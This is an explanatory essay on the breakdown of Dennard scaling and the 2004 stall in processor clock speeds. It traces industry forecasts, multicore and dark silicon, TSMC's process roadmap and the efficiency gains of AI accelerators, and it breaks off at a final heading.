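Processor designers had made the power shortage worse by using so much power to increase speed. The National Research Council cites an analysis of Intel processors from the i486 to the Pentium 4 that removes the effect of better manufacturing. If both were built on the same process, a Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as an i486 but use 23 times as much power, and so about four times as much energy per instruction. Power use grew in proportion to performance raised to an exponent of 1.73.

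The same relation explains the appeal of putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two simpler ones that each use half the power. Each would run at 67% of the original speed (0.5^(1/1.73) ≈ 0.67), so together they could do 34% more work. Four cores with a quarter of the power each would run at 45% of the original speed and could together do 80% more work. These gains require work that divides evenly between the cores, and a program that can use only one core would run more slowly than before.

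In early 2004, Intel was preparing two more fast single-core designs. Tejas was to succeed the Prescott version of the Pentium 4, and Jayhawk was its server equivalent. In May, Intel cancelled both and brought forward its dual-core processors by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*.

Accounts of the reason for the cancellations differ. An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that they had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that faster progress on dual-core chips made it more sensible to move straight to them. The same article mentions reports that both designs used even more power than Prescott. R&D World linked the decision to continued trouble making high-frequency processors at 90 nanometres. In a New York Times report quoted by MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors*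 (2004), John Markoff wrote that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall".

These explanations are compatible, and power is probably the more basic one. Intel may well have been able to manufacture Tejas, but dual-core chips made better business sense, largely because two slower cores used limited power more efficiently. eWeek noted at the time that IBM and Sun Microsystems had already moved to dual-core processors, so the problem was not peculiar to Intel's factories.

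Intel next dropped a 4-gigahertz version of the existing Pentium 4. It had planned the chip for late 2004, postponed it in the summer to early 2005, and cancelled it in October, when its fastest processor ran at 3.6 gigahertz, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). Intel instead promised a 3.8-gigahertz chip with twice as much built-in memory, according to *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*.

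Intel began selling a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in November 2004, and no later Pentium 4 had a faster clock. If frequency had kept growing at the 1990s rate of about 40% a year, Intel would have reached 10 gigahertz in the autumn of 2007. In 2002 the company had talked publicly about taking the design to around that speed.

Clock speeds stalled partly because of heat and partly because designers had already removed most of the logic they could usefully take out of each clock cycle. Removing that logic had supplied about half of the earlier growth in frequency. Even with perfect voltage scaling, frequency would probably have grown only about as fast as transistor speed, roughly 40% per generation. Because voltage scaling failed, that growth would have required too much power.

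The Economist (2004) called the cancellation of the 4-gigahertz chip Intel's clearest admission yet that clock speed was no longer the best gauge of performance. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, insisted that Moore's law would hold for at least another 10 to 15 years. Spooner (2005) reported in eWeek that by August 2005 Intel was promoting performance per watt instead of clock speed. Its next family of multicore processors would use a modified version of a power-saving notebook design that Intel had built.

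### Why the dates range from 2003 to 2007

Writers who describe the end of Dennard scaling give several different years, mainly because they are dating different events.

| Event | Process generation | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage begins to fall more slowly in fast processors | 180 nanometres | 1999 |
| Supply voltage begins to fall more slowly in other chips | 130 nanometres | 2002 |
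| Leakage becomes a significant part of total power, and gate insulators reach 1.2 nanometres | 90 nanometres | 2004 |
| Intel cancels its high-frequency designs and the Pentium 4 reaches 3.8 gigahertz | 90 nanometres | 2004 |
| Intel moves its main processor lines to several cores | 90 and 65 nanometres | 2005–2006 |
| Intel introduces high-k insulators and metal gates | 45 nanometres | 2007 |

Flamm and the National Research Council give 2003 or 2004 because they date the stall in clock frequency or single-processor performance. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) date the breakdown of Dennard scaling to around 2005, and both link it to the move to multicore processors.

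*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to around 2006, but also attributes the cancellation of Tejas and Jayhawk in 2004 to the resulting limit on power. Because that limit must have existed before the cancellations, 2006 is better read as a rough date by which the change was complete.

The Shape of Code dates the end of rising clock frequencies to 2007, the year of the new gate insulator. That date is the hardest to defend, because Intel had abandoned its 4-gigahertz processor three years earlier and the new insulator only partly fixed leakage that was already serious. The date makes more sense for the gate insulator alone, since 2007 was when Intel stopped relying on ever thinner silicon dioxide.

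The most defensible dates are about 1999 to 2002 for voltage scaling and 2004 for clock frequency. No single year is exact, because voltage reductions slowed gradually and manufacturers had never followed Dennard's rules strictly. Clock speeds kept rising between those dates because processors had not yet reached the limits of air cooling and designers could still shorten the clock cycle. The speeds Intel demonstrated publicly were still climbing in 2002, when the supply voltages of its fastest processors had already begun to fall more slowly than Dennard's rules required.

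## What the industry forecast before the stall

About thirty years before clock speeds stalled, chip engineers knew why voltage scaling would eventually fail. But in 2002 Intel was still forecasting 30-gigahertz desktop computers for 2010, and the industry's shared roadmap kept projecting fast growth in clock frequency until 2007.

### Warnings from 1974 to 1999

When Dennard and colleagues set out the scaling rules in their 1974 paper, they also pointed out the flaw. They wrote that a transistor's behaviour below its threshold voltage "does not scale as desired", and that designers of chips that run at room temperature or above would have to accept this. They were mainly worried about DRAMs, whose stored charge can leak away. They did not describe the flaw as a limit on processor speed, and at the voltages of the time it was not one.

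Two decades later, Dennard and two IBM colleagues published *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power* (Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, 1995), which set out guidelines for scaling processors over the next ten years. The central question was which supply voltage to choose. They explained why threshold voltage could not keep falling in proportion and discussed tunnelling through thin insulators. They concluded that neither problem would be serious before 2004.

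Leakage did become a significant part of total power in about 2004, but the forecast was right partly by luck. The guidelines assumed a new process generation every three years. At that pace, the 350-nanometre process of 1995 would have been followed by one of roughly 130 nanometres in 2004, but the fastest processors had reached 90 by then. The year 2004 was also the end of the guidelines' ten-year period, not a calculated date for a stall.

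Engineers at Intel were more worried by 1998. Thompson and colleagues wrote that the previous ten years' trends would be "extremely difficult if not impossible to maintain" without new ways to improve transistors.

The best-known warning came the next year from Fred Pollack, director of Intel's microprocessor research. His *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies* plotted the heat that Intel's processors gave off per square centimetre and marked the levels of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. Processors had already passed the hot plate, and Pollack thought they would soon reach the reactor.

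Pollack expected each generation to cut supply voltage to 0.8 of its old value, not the 0.7 that Dennard's rules require, while clock frequency doubled. For an unchanged circuit, that gives

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency = 0.7 × 0.8² × 2 ≈ 0.9

The circuit takes up half its former area, so power density rises by about 80%. If frequency grows only 1.5-fold, power density still rises by about a third. These results match the range of 30% to 80% per generation that Pollack gave, before counting leakage.

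Pollack then calculated that if a manufacturer held total power at about 66 watts, the area of logic on a die would have to shrink by a quarter each generation, even with the slower growth in frequency. The number of logic transistors could then grow by only 50% per generation, compared with more than 200% in the past. He concluded that power had replaced manufacturing as the constraint on processors.

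Pollack's remedies included putting several processors on one chip and adding more memory to the die, because memory used about a tenth as much power per unit area as logic. These remedies closely match what Intel did after 2004. But Pollack did not foresee the stall, since even his power-limited projections had clock frequency rising 1.5-fold every generation.

### Intel's 30 gigahertz

Patrick Gelsinger, who led Intel's work on processor architecture, repeated Pollack's warning to chip engineers in February 2001. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), he extended the trends in transistor count, die size, voltage and frequency to 2008, and found that the resulting chips would use far too much power to be practical. "I don't think we know to cool a 5000W chip", he told the conference, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*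 (2001).

The same paper ends by predicting that the processor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. A year later Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted that in 2010 a typical desktop computer would run at 30 gigahertz and handheld computers at 5 gigahertz, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002).

Intel's processors had reached 2 gigahertz by 2002, and growth at the 1990s rate of 40% a year would have taken them to 29.5 gigahertz by 2010, almost exactly what Gelsinger forecast. So he forecast that the trend would continue, even though he understood why it could not do so with existing designs.

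One reason may be that an earlier forecast had been much too cautious about clock speed. In 1989, Gelsinger and several colleagues used 20 years of data to predict the processor of 2000. They expected 50 million transistors, close to the Pentium 4's 42 million, and a clock speed of over 250 megahertz. By Gelsinger's figures, frequency rose about 50-fold in the 1990s. From 33 megahertz in 1990, that gives about 1.6 gigahertz, more than six times the forecast. He took this as evidence that Intel had underestimated what its engineers could do. Intel also sold its processors largely on clock speed, so a keynote speaker had little reason to forecast it cautiously.

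Gelsinger soon halved the figure. Shortly before Intel launched its 3-gigahertz Pentium 4, he told a conference in Tokyo to expect 15-gigahertz desktop processors by 2010, IT World Canada reported. Going from 3 to 15 gigahertz in eight years requires clock speeds to grow 22% a year. Under Dennard's rules, a new generation of smaller transistors every two years would raise them about 19% a year. The lower forecast roughly matches the growth expected if designers could no longer remove much logic from each clock cycle but heat never prevented them from using faster transistors.

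### The roadmap, edition by edition

Chip companies and their suppliers published a joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), because makers of equipment and materials needed to know years in advance what chip manufacturers would want. The 2001 edition had more than 800 contributors from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) by Andrew Kahng, who chaired the edition's chip design group.

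Contributors to the roadmap coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it. They called these entries "red bricks", and many of them made a "red brick wall". *1999 ITRS* (Burggraaf, 2000) placed the wall in the 1999 edition just beyond the 100-nanometre generation, which the roadmap expected in 2005. The trade magazine *Solid State Technology* placed it at the 70-nanometre generation, expected in 2008, and noted that earlier editions had also contained red entries.

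The 1999 projections nevertheless continued past the wall to 2014. They included two clock frequencies for fast processors, because signals take longer to cross a chip than to travel within a small block of logic. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* lists the 1999 projections for 2011 as 10 gigahertz for the local clock and 3 gigahertz for the clock across the chip, at a supply voltage of 0.6 volts. When the committee updated the roadmap in 2000, it considered three scenarios for how quickly line widths would shrink and based its new tables on the most optimistic.

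The 2001 edition raised its forecast for the local clock to 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and 28.8 gigahertz in 2016. Kahng told his audience that frequency would no longer double with each generation. The two statements are consistent because projected growth slows from about 32% a year between 2001 and 2005 to about 17% a year until 2016, the rate at which transistors had historically become faster.

Clock speeds had been rising because pipeline stages were getting shorter and transistors were getting faster. Kahng's group recognised that pipeline stages would soon stop getting shorter, and they were roughly right about when. But they wrongly assumed that processors would still benefit fully from faster transistors.

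The roadmap's engineers treated 17% a year as a goal and worked out what voltages and currents it would require. They projected that the threshold voltage of fast transistors would fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.021 in 2010 and 0.003 in 2013, and that leakage would reach 3 microamperes per micrometre of transistor width in 2010. A chip with 100 million of these fast transistors, each one micrometre wide, would then leak 300 amperes. At the planned 0.6 volts, it would use 180 watts before doing any work. The engineers knew about the problem and suggested using the leakiest transistors only where speed mattered and switching off idle parts of the chip.

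The roadmap's forecasts stayed optimistic after Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. Nine months later, in July 2005, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, called the new proposal "significantly more aggressive" on several key scaling parameters, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). The 2005 edition still projected that clock frequency would grow as fast as transistor speed, at about 17% a year, through 2022.

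Two years later, the design group corrected its forecast in the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007), cutting long-run frequency growth to about 8% a year. It cited the recent slowdown in clock speed growth and the need to trade speed for power to keep chips within 200 watts. The roadmap's chapter on processors added maximum power to its reasons why frequency could not keep doubling every generation. Earlier editions had mentioned heat mainly as an argument against very long pipelines.

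At 17% growth a year, frequency would have risen from the 2007 edition's 4.7 gigahertz to about 50 gigahertz in 2022, compared with 14.3 at the new table's lower rate. The 2011 edition appears to have cut growth again, to about 4% a year, although the committee had also changed how it measured frequency.

### The forecasts for 2010

The fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) says that standard commercial processors had not doubled that speed ten years later. The fastest PC processors on sale in 2010 ran at less than 4 gigahertz, so 3.8 gigahertz is a reasonable figure to compare with forecasts for that year. The 1999 roadmap has no column for 2010, so its 2010 figures here are interpolated between 2008 and 2011.

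| Forecast for 2010 | Clock frequency | Multiple of 3.8 GHz | Supply voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, 1999, local clock | 8.4 GHz | 2.2 | 0.7 V |
| Roadmap, 1999, clock across the chip | 2.8 GHz | 0.7 | 0.7 V |
| Intel, February 2001 | 20–30 GHz | 5.3–7.9 | – |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 11.5 GHz | 3.0 | 0.6 V |
| Intel, March 2002 | 30 GHz | 7.9 | – |
| Intel, before the 3 GHz Pentium 4 | 15 GHz | 3.9 | – |
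| Roadmap, 2007 | 5.9 GHz | 1.5 | 1.0 V |

The 1999 forecast for across-chip clock frequency was among the most accurate, but it was based on the assumption that slow wires would limit frequency, when the actual limit was heat.

Much of the error in the other forecasts came from the voltage forecasts. At 1.0 volt instead of 0.6, each switching event uses about 2.8 times as much energy. The roadmap's 2007 edition roughly halved the 2001 edition's frequency forecast for 2010, but a given circuit would still use about 40% more switching power than in the 2001 plan.

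Even the 2007 forecast for 2010 was about 50% too high for PCs, although Intel had already changed course in 2004.

### Targets and predictions

It may be unfair to judge the roadmap as a forecast. Kahng listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" as one of the tensions in writing it, and gave a second, half-serious definition of a red brick as anything that requires billions of dollars of research. Read as a set of requirements, the table for 2010 listed what suppliers would have to invent for progress to continue, and the red entries showed that they might fail.

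Sebastian Nickel, a researcher who later reviewed the roadmaps, was puzzled by the sudden change in the frequency and voltage projections in 2007. He asked several people in the industry whether earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown or had only set ambitious targets until failure became inevitable. Most who replied explained the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to say which was true, writing, "I cannot comment on wishful thinking vs hard facts." He added that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost, and that Texas Instruments had quit far too early.

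Nickel concluded from this reply that which bet is rational depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. A company that wrongly prepares for faster chips wastes some research money, but one that wrongly prepares for the end of progress may lose its business. Engineers could therefore have thought a stall quite likely and still planned for 11.5 gigahertz.

The defence fits the roadmap's transistor speed row better than its clock frequency row. Transistor speed was a target. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) says goals for performance and leakage drove the transistor projections, and the 2007 edition kept the 17% goal for transistors even as it cut the growth of clock frequency. But the design group changed the frequency row partly because actual clock speeds had slowed, as people would revise a prediction. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap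 for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) also describes the roadmap as a document that "predicts the main trends" for the next 15 years. Before 2007, contributors had in effect used the transistor target to forecast processor speed.

Intel's 30-gigahertz forecast is harder to excuse because Gelsinger presented it to the public as the speed a typical desktop computer would reach, not as a goal for suppliers.

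### Limits that never arrived

Plenty of history supported Dennard's remark about losing bets. Semiconductor Engineering reports that people announced the end of optical lithography as early as 1977 and again in 1986. In 1995 Rebecca Henderson published a paper on its "unexpectedly long old age". Moore shared the doubts about its future in his speech that year. The 2001 roadmap forecast that optical lithography would last until the 65-nanometre generation and that its replacement was approaching. The industry was still using optical lithography in 2014.

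Yield was the subject of a similar false alarm. A chart that circulated around 2004 showed yields falling with each new generation. Extending the line gave very poor yields by 28 nanometres, but manufacturers came to regard that generation as a good one. Some of the extrapolations had left out the fall in defects per layer and the fact that manufacturers were adding layers more slowly than before.

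The roadmap's 1999 edition overestimated local clock speeds and underestimated how fast transistors would shrink. It forecast the 70-nanometre generation for 2008, in the middle of one version of the red brick wall. The 2007 edition put the industry at 65 nanometres that year, using the roadmap's measure, the spacing of lines in DRAMs.

After so many failed predictions, engineers had good reason to discount the next one. Moore said that "there is always some type of catastrophe in the future", according to InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay ‘Forever’*. But most of these false alarms concerned how small transistors could get and how many would work, so they were weak evidence about whether a chip could use all its transistors at full speed without overheating.

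### Which red bricks could move

Engineers around 2000 faced several unsolved problems at once, and the roadmap marked them all in the same colour. They handled the gate insulator problem well. Kahng's presentation predicted high-k materials in mobile chips in 2005 and in fast processors in 2007 or later, which proved accurate for Intel. Existing lithography lasted far longer than engineers expected, but nobody solved the threshold voltage problem.

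A careful reader could have predicted that the thermal voltage would be the obstacle that remained, because new materials and better optics could remove the others but could not change it.

Neither the date of the stall nor the industry's response followed from the physics alone. The date also depended on how much heat customers would tolerate, how much leakage manufacturers would accept, and how much power designers could save elsewhere. By 1999, Intel's researchers had proposed putting several processors on one chip, and by early 2001 IBM had adopted the approach for its POWER4. But Pollack and Gelsinger expected extra processors to accompany rising clock speeds, and after 2004 the extra processors largely replaced clock-speed increases.

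## 2007 to 2026: what slowed and what continued

Clock frequency and transistor counts had risen together for decades, but in this period frequency nearly stopped rising. Transistors kept shrinking, and the number in the largest chips kept doubling about every two years.

| Quantity | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 40% a year in the 1990s | About 2.5% a year, 2004–2024 |
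| Single-processor performance | 52% a year until 2003 | 23% a year, then 12%, then about 3% |
| Transistors in the largest chips | Doubling about every two years | Doubling about every two years, 2000–2024 |
| Logic density | Doubling about every two years at best | Doubling about every ten years in plans for 2025–2029 |
| SRAM density | Doubling roughly every generation | Doubling about every 13 years, 2020–2028 |
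| DRAM density | Doubling every 26 months | Doubling about once a decade |
| Cost per transistor | Falling 17.5% a year in the decade to 2015 | Little or no fall |
| Computation per unit of energy | Doubling every 1.6 years | Doubling every 2.6 years since 2000 |

SRAM is the fast memory that designers build into a processor's own die, usually with six transistors per bit.

### Clock frequency and single processors

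The fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. At that rate, clock frequency would take about 28 years to double.

The best-known series on single-processor performance comes from a textbook by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson. In their data, performance grew about 25% a year until the mid-1980s, mostly because of better transistors, and about 52% a year after that, when better processor designs added to the growth. Growth fell to 23% a year after 2003, 12% after 2011 and about 3% after 2015. Performance therefore rose about ninefold between 2003 and 2018, but would have risen more than 500-fold if growth had stayed at 52% a year.

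Estimates of single-threaded performance growth in the first years after the stall vary widely. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, quotes William Dally of the chip designer NVIDIA as predicting 19% a year and later finding that it was closer to 5%. A graph from AMD suggested that performance had begun to fall. Part of the disagreement may come from compilers that split a supposedly single-processor benchmark across several cores, which raises its score. In 2018, O'Reilly's notice of a talk by Patterson put the previous year's improvement at only 3%.

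### Why transistor counts stayed on trend

The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip of 2024 has more than 200 billion, according to MUFG's *Huang's Law Replaces Moore's Law Using Software on a Chip* (2026). Blackwell is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images and now use them for most AI work. Moore's 1975 method also works for this comparison, with approximate die areas.

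| Contributor | Pentium 4 | Blackwell | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 0.19 million | 125 million | 650-fold | 9.3 |
| Area of one die | 217 mm² | 800 mm² | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Dies sold as one chip | 1 | 2 | 2-fold | 1.0 |
| Transistors per chip | 42 million | 200 billion | 4,800-fold | 12.2 |

Twelve doublings in 24 years is the rate Moore forecast in 1975. Density alone doubled only every 31 months, and even that overstates the improvement in manufacturing, because a GPU repeats simple units that pack more tightly than the varied logic of a Pentium 4. Larger dies made up part of the difference, but they cannot grow further because lithography machines cannot print much more than 850 square millimetres in one exposure, known as the reticle limit. NVIDIA then joined two dies together.

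Chips that did not grow in this way fell behind the pace of doubling every two years. Hennessy and Patterson (2019) found in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* that by 2018 Intel's processors had about a fifteenth as many transistors as that pace would have produced.

### Energy per computation

Computation per unit of energy rises about 76-fold in ten years if it doubles every 1.6 years, but 14-fold if it doubles every 2.6 years. Koomey first found the slower rate in data that ended before 2011, and AMD's figures for 2008 to 2016 matched it almost exactly. Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016), which Koomey wrote with an AMD engineer, adds that putting several cores on a chip did not restore the faster rate.

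According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient supercomputer in late 2013 performed 4.5 billion operations per joule, and the most efficient in 2023 performed 65.4 billion. Efficiency therefore also doubled every 2.6 years over this period.

Energy efficiency gains slowed more for individual transistors than for whole computers. The Shape of Code fitted curves to the energy a transistor uses each time it switches, and the fitted rates imply that this energy halved every 16 months at first but only every 38 months later. If both sets of figures are right, whole computers have improved a little faster than their transistors since the slowdown, presumably because designers have reduced wasted energy.

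### Several cores and Amdahl's law

The first multicore processors for general use had two identical cores, and some now have dozens, according to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024). The benefit depends on how much of a program the cores can share. Amdahl's law, as given in *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020), is

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ S)

Here f is the share of the original running time that can be divided among cores, and S is the speedup of that share, which is at most the number of cores.

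Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 10 of those seconds consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. On 64 cores the other 90 seconds shrink to 1.4, so the program takes 11.4 seconds and runs 8.8 times as fast. No number of cores could make it run more than ten times as fast. For 10 of the 11.4 seconds, 63 of the cores are idle, and they waste energy unless the chip can switch them off.

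Hennessy (2020) lists Amdahl's law as the reason the "easy" multicore era ended. But the law assumes that the problem stays the same size. People who get a bigger machine often give it a bigger problem, and the part of the work that cores can share usually grows faster than the rest. Drawing an image or multiplying two large matrices consists almost entirely of independent arithmetic, so f, the fraction of the work that cores can share, is very close to 1. Word processors and web browsers gained much less from extra cores.

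### Dark silicon

Heat limited multicore chips too. At constant voltage and clock frequency, a chip with twice as many circuits uses about 1.4 times as much power. Without better cooling, only 71% of the circuits can run at once after one generation, and about half after two. Engineers call the part that must stay off "dark silicon".

Small voltage cuts greatly affect this calculation. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) puts the actual reduction at about 15% per generation, which is just enough to keep every circuit running at the old clock frequency. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) describes voltage scaling as having essentially stopped, in which case the dark share grows quickly.

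Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the best-known forecast in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011). They projected transistor speed and power over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres, and used data on real processors to work out the best performance a core could give for its area and power. They then estimated how fast a set of parallel benchmark programs would run on chips with many such cores and a fixed die area and power budget. Some of the chips were organised like GPUs.

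At 22 nanometres, 21% of the chip would have to stay off, and at 8 nanometres, more than half would. Even with the industry roadmap's optimistic transistor figures, the programs would run only 7.9 times as fast on average by 2024, compared with 32 times as fast if performance had doubled every generation.

*AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) argues that the study confused a physical limit with Amdahl's law and declared the end of parallelism too early. The objection is partly fair, because the 7.9-fold figure depends on how well the chosen programs divide among cores and so is not a limit for every kind of work. The figure looks sound as a forecast for general-purpose processors, given how slowly they improved, but it was a poor guide to AI chips, whose designers changed the arithmetic as well as the number of cores and did not keep to a fixed power budget.

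*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) made a more extreme forecast, that 99% of a chip would soon be dark, and it failed more clearly. Designers had several ways to avoid this, which *Dark Memory* lists from a paper by Michael Taylor. They could make the die smaller, run more of it slowly at low voltage, or fill it with specialised circuits that each work only some of the time. Taylor's last option was to replace the transistor with a new technology, which he called "technology magic". Memory also helps, because most of a large on-chip memory is idle at any moment.

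### New transistor shapes

Manufacturers also changed the transistor. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above. In 2012 Intel began selling processors in which the channel stands up as a thin fin with the gate on three sides. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has since moved to "nanosheets", which are stacked thin sheets of silicon with the gate wrapped around each one. N2 is the first nanosheet process it has put into production, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025).

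A gate that surrounds the channel turns the transistor off more sharply. In the leakage formula, this lowers the factor α, which was about 1.3 in flat transistors. But α cannot fall below 1, where the thermal voltage alone limits how sharply the transistor turns off. Going from 1.3 to 1 would allow a 23% lower threshold voltage with the same leakage. If the supply voltage fell in proportion, switching energy would drop by 41%. One generation of Dennard scaling cut it by 64%, and manufacturers could repeat that cut as long as voltages kept falling. Better gate control also allows a shorter channel, so the new shapes helped increase density as well.

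### What a new process offers in late 2026

TSMC has been making chips with its N2 process since late 2025. Sohail (2026) reported in July that one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month (*TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*). The table gives TSMC's figures for the processes after N2, taken from TSMC (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Change of process | Planned production | Density | Power at the same speed |
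|---|---|---|---|
| N2P to A16 | 2026–2027 | 7–10% higher | 15–20% lower |
| N2P to N2U | 2028 | 2–3% higher | 8–10% lower |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | 23% higher for logic, 20% for a whole chip | 25–30% lower |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | 6% higher | Not given |

Process names no longer describe any dimension on the chip, so "2-nanometre" is only a label. A16 is in effect the N2P process with its power wiring moved to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front. Kevin Zhang of TSMC said in April that A16 would be ready in 2026 but volume production would begin in 2027. In November TSMC expected large-scale production to start around the end of the year, according to 凤凰网's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's forum in Munich.

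From N2 in 2025 to A13 in 2029, logic density rises by about 30%. At that pace it doubles about every ten years, compared with every two years under the old standard step. A14 fits 20% more circuits than N2 in the same area, and each uses 25–30% less power at the same speed, so a fully active chip would give off 10–16% less heat per unit area. The dark silicon problem therefore need not get worse with this step, partly because density is growing so slowly.

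SRAM density has grown more slowly than logic density. TSMC used an SRAM cell of the same size in its 5-nanometre process of 2020 and the main version of its 3-nanometre process. N2 then raised density by a little less than 20%, to about 38 megabits per square millimetre, and A14 should reach 48, roughly 50% more than the 5-nanometre process achieved eight years earlier. SRAM takes up a large share of the area of processors and AI chips, so this slows the growth of the whole chip's density. Hennessy's slides from January 2026 list SRAM among the hurdles for AI hardware.

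Cost per transistor is harder to measure, because manufacturers publish neither their costs nor, usually, their prices. 凤凰网 reports that wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027. For a customer, an increase of that size would cancel the density gain of an entire new process:

price per transistor ∝ wafer price ÷ density = 1.20 ÷ 1.20 = 1

The figure is an upper estimate, and strong demand for AI chips may be raising TSMC's profit margins as well as its costs. Still, density growth of about 7% a year can offset only small increases in the cost of processing a wafer. By contrast, Mack estimated that the area per transistor shrank by about 25% a year in the decade to 2015.

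The fall in the price of computing had slowed as well. Grace (2017) estimated that computing had once become ten times cheaper about every four years, but that the same drop now took about twelve. Grace warned that the records contained many conflicting numbers.

Moore's 1995 prediction that cost would increasingly determine the pace of chip progress looks better now than it did in 2005. A new generation of lithography machines, called High-NA, can draw finer lines. TSMC plans to do without them through 2029, and Zhang described them as "very, very expensive". Intel plans to use them for its 14A process.

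### Why specialised chips do more with the same transistors

A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy handling instructions. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives the example of adding two 16-bit numbers, where the addition takes 0.032 picojoules and handling the instruction takes about 250. By Hennessy's figures, arithmetic takes up 21% of an Intel processor core and control circuits take up 30%. In the second version of Google's TPU, a chip for neural networks, arithmetic takes up 39% and control 2%.

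Neural networks suit such chips because they consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which a chip can divide among thousands of arithmetic units. Hennessy and Patterson report that the first TPU ran Google's neural networks 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor, with more than 80 times the performance per watt.

Dally, now NVIDIA's chief scientist, gave the most detailed account of later gains in a lecture published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). GPU performance on AI work rose 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024. Dally gave figures for four of the contributors, which leaves a factor of 13 for complex instructions. This is plausible because the 2023 slides put the gain from complex instructions at about 12.5-fold.

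| Contributor | Gain | Share of doublings | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 32-fold | 41% | From 4 bits, at most two more halvings |
| Complex instructions | 13-fold | 30% | About 11% |
| Better manufacturing process | 3-fold | 13% | Continues slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2-fold | 8% | Depends on the model |
| Two dies instead of one | 2-fold | 8% | Continues, with more silicon and power |

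Smaller transistors supplied only about an eighth of the doublings. Dally measured the manufacturing process by its performance per watt, which tripled in 12 years, a rate of one doubling every seven and a half years.

In 2012 GPUs did most neural-network arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can use 4-bit ones. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move.

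Four bits can represent only 16 values. To make four-bit numbers accurate enough, NVIDIA gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale and cuts off rare extreme values, which leaves more of the 16 values for the range where most numbers lie. Dally says this makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) call it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. According to NUS (2026), Dally expects further progress below four bits: "I think cleverness will continue pushing us forward." Both can be right for a few years, but a number cannot have less than one bit, so the 32-fold gain cannot happen again.

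Short numbers also complicate claims about energy limits, which have to specify the type of operation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the limit for current technology at about 100 femtojoules per operation and says that the best systems are approaching it. But an experimental NVIDIA chip in Dally's 2023 slides performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, or about 10 femtojoules each.

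**Complex instructions.** Fetching and decoding one GPU instruction takes about 30 picojoules. A single multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so an instruction that does only that spends 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. In 2017 NVIDIA added an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. It does 128 operations, which cut the overhead to about a fifth of the total energy. In current GPUs the overhead is about 11% of the energy of the arithmetic, so removing it would improve efficiency by only about 11%. Like Moore's circuit and device cleverness, this source of gains consisted of removing waste and has run out.

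NVIDIA's chips can run twice as fast by skipping zeros if two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that nobody uses the feature. If so, the real gain is 2,500-fold.

### How fast AI chips improve on a fixed kind of arithmetic

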